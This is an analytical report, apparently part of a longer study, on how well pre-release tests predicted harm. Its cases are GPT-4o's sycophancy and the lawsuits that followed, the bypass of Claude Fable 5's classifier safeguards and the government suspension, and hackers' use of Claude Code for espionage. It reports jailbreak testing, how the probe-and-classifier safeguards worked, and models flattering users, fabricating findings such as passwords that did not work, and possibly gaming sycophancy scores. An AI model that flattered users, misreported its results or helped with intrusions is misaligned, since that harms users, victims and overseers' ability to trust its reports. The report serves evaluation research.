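The update was in use for five days at most. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so exposure was large, but there appears to be no published count of people harmed. Most of the evidence about those days concerns how the model behaved.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI restored the late-March version of GPT-4o, which was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Most reports of harm concern GPT-4o over this longer period, or ChatGPT in general.

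Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These reports can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. Nor do they establish how common such crises were, because nobody knows how many cases the reporters missed. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress that spring. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on sycophantic models and novice problem-solvers, notes that researchers do not fully understand how sycophancy affects users.

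OpenAI published its first estimates of distress among users in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

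These are estimates of how many users appeared to be in distress, and many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot. OpenAI also made the estimates after GPT-5 had become the default, so they don't measure GPT-4o's effects. The estimates are fairly uncertain too. OpenAI says that small changes in method can change the numbers a lot because these conversations are so rare, and that it accepts some false alarms to find them. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

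### The lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before OpenAI released HH, so the update can't explain how those conversations started.

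Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). A California court brought twelve cases together in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Further suits allege other kinds of harm. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that GPT-4o had planned her withdrawal from her medication.

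Eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of other suits, and the states' allegations have not been proved in court (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). The states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the eight complaints are not independent evidence of harm.

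Not all of the lawsuits concern GPT-4o. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes conversations between January and April 2026, mostly after GPT-4o had left ChatGPT. Some cases have survived early legal challenges. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause a suit over a murder-suicide because a parallel state case would not resolve all the claims. But no court appears to have found that any version of ChatGPT caused a death or injury.

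### The tests OpenAI has since added

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release for problems such as deception or a flawed personality, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would give expert testing more weight, let some volunteers try models early, and add sycophancy tests to its release process.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes one of these sycophancy tests, in which lower scores are better. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, about 64% lower. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The test results therefore matched the direction of the change and came fairly close to its size.

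This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the live figures were preliminary. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of scoring produced the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well, much as HH had learned to earn thumbs-ups. The card gives no score for HH, although running the new test on that withdrawn update would easily show whether the test would have detected the problem.

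In August 2025, three months after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI released GPT-5 without standard pre-release tests for two known problems: emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. It added both tests in October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 51% of the August model's replies were acceptable on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health. Like OpenAI's other sets of difficult prompts, these tests do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

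OpenAI published test results for an improved version of GPT-5, along with estimates from real use. The table shows how much unacceptable replies fell between the August and October versions, both in the tests and in real use. The test figures are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

| | Fall in the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 89% | 65% |
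| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly indicated that all three problems would become less common, but two of them overstated the improvement. For psychosis and mania, the test implied that about 11% of the bad replies would remain, while OpenAI estimates that 35% remained in real use. One likely reason is that the tests used difficult cases, on which the August model scored very low and had a lot of room to improve. OpenAI published both sets of figures after the October version was in use, so they are not a forecast.

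The judgments behind such scores are also uncertain. When clinicians rated replies to users in distress, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

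## Claude Fable 5: safeguard testing and the bypass reported after launch

The two OpenAI cases concern how a model behaves with ordinary users. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had to forecast how well the safeguards would withstand deliberate attempts to break them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By the evening of 12 June, Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass the safeguards, the US government had imposed export controls, and Anthropic had suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

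### How the safeguards worked

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a test in which Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for part of the Firefox browser in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable public model, did so in 8.8%. Fable 5 could do the same as Mythos 5 if someone got past its safeguards, so the case for releasing it depended heavily on them.

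The main safeguard against hacking had two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screened all traffic and passed anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helped decide whether to block it. When a request was blocked, Opus 4.8 usually answered it instead. Anthropic also set the system to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. It calls these requests the safety margin.

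In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock:

- A **minor** jailbreak gets an answer that the system blocked mainly as a precaution.
- A **narrow harmful** jailbreak unblocks one specific kind of harmful behaviour.
- A **universal** jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic published this list after the suspension. In the system card it had distinguished only between universal jailbreaks and those that work on a single task.

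### The tests before launch

The testing took thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several private firms took part.

Most of the testers tried to make a model complete hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually do, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not a lack of ability.

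| Who attacked | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Answers to single questions within hours, and some steps of longer attacks after about two more days |
| Public bounty (cash rewards for jailbreaks) | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two single-task jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions |
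| Three security firms | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One firm completed a Firefox task and several simpler ones, and the others completed none |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

These results are good, but the conditions were easier on the safeguards than real use would be. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the testing was on a different model with similar safeguards. It also acknowledges that bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through its programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

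UK AISI's result was the most worrying, and it came from the launch version of the safeguards. The institute had not managed to get complete long attacks reliably, but it was still working on this when Anthropic released the model. It also warned that its times did not measure how strong the safeguards were, because it had needed to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 at that time largely because it felt more confident in the safeguards.

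### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic made its most specific forecast in the system card, where it said it did not expect the classifiers to be perfect but did expect them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". In its launch post, Anthropic added that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make such jailbreaks so slow and costly to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

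On 12 June, after the government's order, Anthropic restated the forecast in more detail. It said people could find narrow jailbreaks in any developer's model and would probably find universal ones eventually, but that universal ones would take a great deal of resources to produce.

The prediction about narrow jailbreaks was almost certain to come true, since testers had already found some. The prediction about universal jailbreaks was riskier but vague, because Anthropic did not say how many experts it had in mind or what would count as a failure. UK AISI had got answers to single hacking questions within hours. The safeguards had therefore fallen short of "several days" before the launch if those answers count as a failure, but not if only complete, multi-step attacks do.

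Anthropic's wording also changed. At launch it said outside testers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", and that UK AISI had made progress towards one. Three days later it said simply that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

### The suspension and return

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Executives from other technology companies reportedly raised concerns too. The Decoder says the order came after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily.

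Anthropic received the order on Friday evening. It barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that Anthropic and the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, both said they had agreed on a release with new safeguards.

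Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The 99% figure is a fairly modest result because it covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block one that nobody has reported.

### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

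Anthropic argues that the bypass gave people nothing they could not get elsewhere. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

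Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI models.

The government's reasons are much less well documented. Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern. A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had made its argument about other models to officials, but they still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. The press reports also mention fears of unauthorised access from China.

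Anthropic looked at the answers that Amazon's researchers had obtained, while officials may have been thinking about the much more powerful abilities behind the safeguards. A technique that gets easy answers might get harder ones with more work. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats, which fits this reading. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but it does not describe any attempt to get harder answers with it.

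Anthropic's account is also somewhat inconsistent. On 12 June it described a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, but it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. It counts the bypass as minor, yet in a later post it lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. This exploit was evidently easy, which may be why Anthropic was not worried about it.

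Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in getting the model back on sale. Amazon's report does not appear to be public. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own researchers rated very highly.

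### How the forecast turned out

People did find a narrow jailbreak within three days. This is only weak evidence that the tests forecast well, because almost any new model would have had the same result.

The forecast about universal jailbreaks has not clearly failed. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had discovered one for Fable 5, but the public had been able to attack the model for only about three days by then, which left little time to find one. Anthropic also does not appear to have published how long Amazon's researchers needed, which would help show how much effort even a narrow jailbreak took.

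Anthropic's tests indicated reasonably well what kind of jailbreak people would find first. They did not help Anthropic foresee the suspension, even though the US government had taken part in the testing. The suspension depended on how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, and Anthropic says there was no agreed standard for this.

Criminals and spies have misused other Claude models for hacking. Amazon's technique got past a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, but there appears to be no public report of anyone using it in an attack, and it has caused no known harm.

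### What testers have found since July

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a public programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and invited researchers to submit any hacking-related jailbreaks they found. Anthropic does not appear to have published results, so outsiders can't tell whether it has received no serious reports or has not disclosed them.

The main later evidence is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor it released on 1 September. Anthropic wrote there that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or another new model, Opus 5.

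This claim is weaker than the one Anthropic made in June. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a model with dangerous abilities. A universal jailbreak might not qualify if experts took three months to find it and kept it secret.

Trajectory Labs, the outside firm that had completed the Firefox task in the earlier tests, also spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 before its release and found no universal jailbreak. It obtained a working exploit in four sessions, but a less capable model did essential parts of the work each time. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, but does not present this as a test result.

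The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to put 200 questions to Fable 5.1. Half were harmful, and half could help both attackers and defenders. The automated attacker got useful information on two questions, both in the second group. Anthropic also reran its own automated attacks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with a revised set of tasks, and found the two models about equally robust.

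### Why the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure

*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a vendor of AI security tools, found that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

Falling counts are a decent sign that a developer has dealt with familiar techniques. But a developer can train its classifiers on public techniques, so success against them may not carry over to new ones.

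Counting jailbreaks also gives each one equal weight. If people find 50 ways to get harmless debugging advice from one model and a single way to get working ransomware from another, the second model is more dangerous, though its count is lower. The number found also depends on how many people are looking and what they are paid, so a famous model with a generous bounty may look worse than an obscure one that nobody has attacked.

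The least obvious problem is that the developer decides what counts as a jailbreak by choosing which requests to block. Fable 5's large safety margin blocked more harmless requests, and getting past any of those blocks could count as a minor jailbreak. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would probably not count as a jailbreak in September.

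### A scale for severity

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

| | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
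| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
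| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work or remains confidential | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the level, but a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

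Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. If a jailbreak let a model find the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

If Anthropic is right about the Amazon technique, it would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. Officials would presumably have scored it higher. The scale would have helped Anthropic and the officials see where they disagreed. Someone would still have had to choose the comparison models and decide how much effort to put into the technique before scoring it, and a developer that made those choices alone would be judging its own safeguards.

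Severity ratings would be a better outcome measure than a simple count if assessors record the date and what other tools could do at the time. The ratings would still measure only what an attacker could do with a jailbreak, not whether anyone did it.

### Why safeguard tests go out of date

A safeguard test covers one version of the safeguards and the attacks that testers know about and have time to try. After release, both the attacks and the safeguards change.

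Attackers can keep going after testers run out of time or money. The public bounty before Fable 5's release involved roughly 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and if 100 of them spent ten hours each trying to bypass its safeguards, they would match the bounty's total hours.

New attack methods can also make old test results obsolete. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. Safeguards that passed every test in January could have failed in March even if they hadn't changed.

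Developers improve their defences in the meantime. Government testers found a universal jailbreak for an earlier set of safeguards, and Anthropic reworked those safeguards in response. Before Fable 5's launch, Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying UK AISI's February technique on an Opus 4.8 model with Fable 5's safeguards, and found no universal jailbreak. It also had a more limited jailbreak that worked on an earlier version of the safeguards. The update slowed this attack, but Trajectory Labs adapted the jailbreak to the launch version in five days.

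The broader trend seems similar. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but it was taking longer to find universal jailbreaks.

Constant patching makes it hard to check a forecast afterwards and biases any comparison of tests with outcomes. Anthropic's test results from early June describe safeguards that the company changed before 1 July. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in the new version, the original tests may have been right about the old one, or the changes may have prevented a failure that the tests missed.

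## Cyber capability tests and the misuse of Claude Code for espionage

The Fable 5 bypass led to no known attack, but nine months earlier hackers had used Anthropic's models to break into real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the attacks in detail. Anthropic had tested the models' hacking ability before releasing them, so this is a rare chance to compare a capability test with a known case of misuse.

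### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected, and published its report on 13 November. It calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The report gives no start date for the campaign.

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins but did not give an exact number or name the victims.

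People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the work in between. The report gives typical times for two stages:

| | Claude's work | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and using it to break in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests, which a person could not have matched, but does not explain how it arrived at the percentage. It is also unclear whether the tactical work includes building the software that ran the attacks.

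Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The misuse in this campaign led to actual harm, because the group stole credentials and sensitive data from its victims. Anthropic gives no estimate of their losses.

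The report also doesn't name the model the group used. The most capable candidates are Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign.

### What the tests had found

In its May system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic reports results from "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must hack into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

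| Type of challenge | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Encryption | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Insecure software on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Working out how a compiled program works | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Anthropic also gave Opus 4 a special toolkit and had it attack three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks, each with 25 to 50 machines. Opus 4 generally did better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the card gives no scores. Sonnet 4 was not tested on the ranges. Anthropic concluded that neither new model had "catastrophically risky" hacking abilities.

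Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 more lightly because it considered the model only a small improvement. According to its *System Card Addendum* (2025), Anthropic ran only some of the cyber tests and did no expert red-teaming, and governments did no new testing. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark, and Opus 4 solved 16. In May, Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges. The two sets overlap too much for the missing challenges to explain the whole drop, so chance or changes in the test setup must have affected the scores. Either could also explain Opus 4.1's small lead.

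Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has the clearest conclusions about risk. Sonnet 4.5 was the best model yet at capture-the-flag challenges, and it did about as well as Opus 4.1 or better on nearly every cyber test. Anthropic reports results for four simulated networks, but on five others, no Claude model obtained any of the important data, even with several tries each. Anthropic took this as a sign of "a critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish.

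Red-teamers also thought Sonnet 4.5 could not conduct mostly autonomous or advanced operations. Anthropic concluded that no current model could substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyberattacks. The hackers must have used an earlier and probably weaker model, so these conclusions should apply to it too.

### Whether the tests measured the right abilities

The tests covered much of what the hackers needed. The break-in that Anthropic describes in most detail exploited server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a web server send requests on their behalf. The models did best on web applications in May, and Opus 4 solved all 11 easy web challenges. The hackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and the models had similar tools in the tests.

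But the scores did not reflect Claude's false claims. With 30 attempts at each challenge, a model could falsely claim success 29 times, succeed once and still get full credit. In a real operation, somebody has to check each claim, and acting on a false one wastes time or may alert the victim.

The model also worked alone in the tests, with no expert to choose promising targets or notice when it had gone wrong, both of which GTG-1002's members could do.

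Safeguard tests, not capability tests, measure whether a model will agree to help. Anthropic reported in August that Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of single prohibited requests in English. That result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a skilled group that keeps trying for days. Anthropic also tested the model's willingness to write malicious code as an agent, but reported only that it complied about as often as Opus 4.

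### Whether the conclusion about risk held

Anthropic's narrowest conclusion, that its models could not substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic attacks, has held up. The November report describes espionage against a few organisations, which is serious but not catastrophic.

The statement about autonomy is much harder to defend. At the end of September, Anthropic reported that its best model could not carry out mostly autonomous operations. Six weeks later, it described an operation in which an earlier model had done 80–90% of the tactical work. In *baybar's Shortform*, the forum user baybar argued that the system card underestimated a dangerous ability, and was coming to expect system cards to understate what models can do, at least in some respects.

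One reply to baybar suggested that Anthropic may already have known about the campaign when it wrote the card, but did not count it as mostly autonomous. That is possible, because the model had to complete the whole attack alone in the tests, while in the campaign it could stop at key points for a few minutes of human judgment. A model that fails the tests every time may still save a hacker most of a day's work when it can get that help.

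Another reply was that it doesn't matter much whether a model can conduct advanced operations if simple ones are enough. Many organisations have weak defences, and the tools for attacking them are free and fairly easy to use.

The tests also require more reliability than an attacker needs. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into any given organisation, and each attempt is independent of the others. If it were tested five times on a network with the same odds, it would have about a 59% chance of failing every time. A group that used it to attack 30 organisations would break into three on average, and would have about a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

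Anthropic seems to have made this mistake explicitly in May. The card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 says that consistent success against insecure software on a remote server is probably a minimum requirement for a model to help meaningfully with cyber operations. Neither model met it. Opus 4 solved only 5 of the 9 challenges and Sonnet 4 only 3, even with 30 attempts at each. If GTG-1002 used one of these models, it got a great deal of help from a model below Anthropic's supposed minimum.

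The scores may therefore have been roughly right. In the tests, the models were good at easy web attacks, inconsistent at harder tasks and poor at completing long attacks alone, and Claude performed similarly in the campaign. The main error was assuming that such a model would be of little use to skilled attackers.

Anthropic had considered the right kind of attacker. One of the main concerns listed in the May card is that elite groups could run many more operations in parallel. The Sonnet 4.5 card adds that a state-backed group might benefit even if a model did only a smaller part of the attack. But when Anthropic judged the risk, it relied heavily on tests of what the model could do alone.

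The tests may still have underestimated the model. GTG-1002 had built its own software for coordinating many copies of Claude, which may have brought out abilities that Anthropic's setup did not. In one comparison published by Anthropic, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 found machines on the target network with a specialised toolkit but never found the network with ordinary tools. Running GTG-1002's software on the same ranges would show how much difference it made, but Anthropic does not appear to have published such a test.

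The trend in test scores was a better warning than any single score. In a shorter post with the same title as its report, Anthropic says its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The company had expected misuse to develop too, but was surprised by how quickly it did so at scale.

### Doubts about the report

Several security researchers questioned Anthropic's account of how much Claude did alone, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Johnson reported for CyberScoop that the British researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of transparency in Anthropic's report and said it described things that were already achievable. He also objected that Anthropic had left out indicators of compromise, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. These are technical traces, such as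 the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since its report recommends that security teams use AI for defence.

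The complaint about evidence is reasonable, because outsiders can't check the 80–90% estimate, the number of break-ins or the link to the Chinese state. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

The complaint about novelty is partly right. Johnson notes that researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. But no state-backed group before this one seems to have used a similar method successfully against real targets.

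Anthropic's tests look worst if its own description of the campaign is accurate. If the critics are right that hackers could have done the same things about as easily without Claude, the model added little to the harm, and Anthropic was right to consider the risk low.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a detailed reply to these criticisms, but its next major report on misuse, in September 2026, includes indicators of compromise for several groups.

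### How misuse becomes known

Much of what the public knows about the misuse of AI models for hacking comes from the developers. Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates suspicious accounts and publishes selected cases. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports about their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It says that the way GTG-1002 operated has since spread to every type of attacker the team investigated, including individuals. Three of the cases show how serious the outcomes have become:

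| Who | Whom they targeted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority, and emails from at least eight organisations |
| Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Technology, airline and energy companies, among others | Over a terabyte of data from one company, including millions of payment card records |
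| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Students' personal data from one company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency |

These reports come much closer to measuring harm than any pre-release test does, but they are still poor data for judging how well the tests predict harm.

Anthropic says the cases are not typical and that it chose them because they were notable and new. The report therefore can't show how common misuse is or whether it is increasing. If next year's report contains twice as many cases, there may have been more attacks, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

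The report also names only the families of the models the attackers used, which were Anthropic's Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large). Each family includes several versions with different test results, so readers can't match most of the cases to a particular system card. The same problem limits the comparison for GTG-1002.

A developer can see what people do with its models on its own service, but not what an attacker does with another company's model or with an open-weight model run privately. Attackers who use stolen access keys are also hard to spot, because their activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic found that campaign, but nobody knows how many similar ones it has missed.

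Developers also see little of what happens to the victims. In one case, the hackers claimed they could remotely control electric-car chargers in people's homes, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim. Evidence from the victims' side can help. In July 2026, Microsoft independently described the method the Russian group had used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi. No comparable account of GTG-1002 from a victim or an outside investigator appears to be public.

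Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos models, and notes that their safeguards greatly reduce what attackers can do with them. But attackers also had much less opportunity to misuse these models than the older ones, because Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of the nine months covered and Anthropic restricted access to the Mythos models throughout. The absence of reported misuse therefore doesn't by itself show that these models are safe.

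### How cyber tests have changed

Newer models score so high on some of the older tests that those tests are nearly useless for measuring further progress. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 solved about half of its Cybench challenges, with 30 attempts at each. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this 2026 model solved all 35 of its challenges on the first attempt.

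Testers have therefore moved towards longer simulated attacks. UK AISI built a range in which a model must complete 32 steps to finish an attack on a network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The range tests whether a model can use what it learns at one step to complete the next over a long operation, which capture-the-flag challenges mostly don't test.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. An attacker with many targets, like GTG-1002, does not need a reliable model, so even a 7% success rate could be enough.

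No published study appears to have compared models' success on cyber ranges with their success against real networks that have people defending them. Anthropic based the ranges in the Sonnet 4.5 card on past attacks or real networks. That makes the tests more realistic, but it doesn't show that models with higher scores go on to break into more organisations.

Defenders could make a model much less successful in a real attack than in a test. A model that fails during a test can usually start again with no penalty, so a 30% success rate would make eventual success almost certain over many independent attempts. A failed attack on a real company may set off an alarm, and staff can then block the attacker and fix the flaw before a second attempt.

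But AI can also help attackers avoid detection. Anthropic reports that the Russian group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. A range without security software would not test this ability, so it could underestimate the danger to a defended network.

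## Capabilities found after release with better methods

Nobody appears to have measured how much GTG-1002's software added to Claude's hacking ability. On other tests, researchers have sometimes doubled or tripled the same model's score by using different methods. Gains like these suggest that later users can get much more out of a model than its testers did.

### A score belongs to a model and a method

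UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common ways to bring out a model's abilities. Testers can prompt it to break a task into steps, give it tools such as a command line, have several copies criticise each other, or generate many answers and keep the best. They can also train the model further (fine-tuning). The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, controls its memory and which tools it can use.

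Test results also depend on the computing budget, which testers usually set in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, states that a Cybench score reported without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". UK AISI includes the budget when it states a result. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its own tests.

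The number of attempts, such as the 30 that Anthropic allowed at each hacking challenge, can change a score just as much.

The elicitation gap is the difference between two scores of the same model on the same test:

gap = score with the better method − score with the original method

If a model scores 31% in the original test and 54% with better software, the gap is 23 percentage points. The model version, the tasks and the scoring rule have to stay the same, or the gap will include the effects of other changes. It also helps to report the ratio, because a rise from 1% to 4% is only 3 points but means the model succeeds four times as often.

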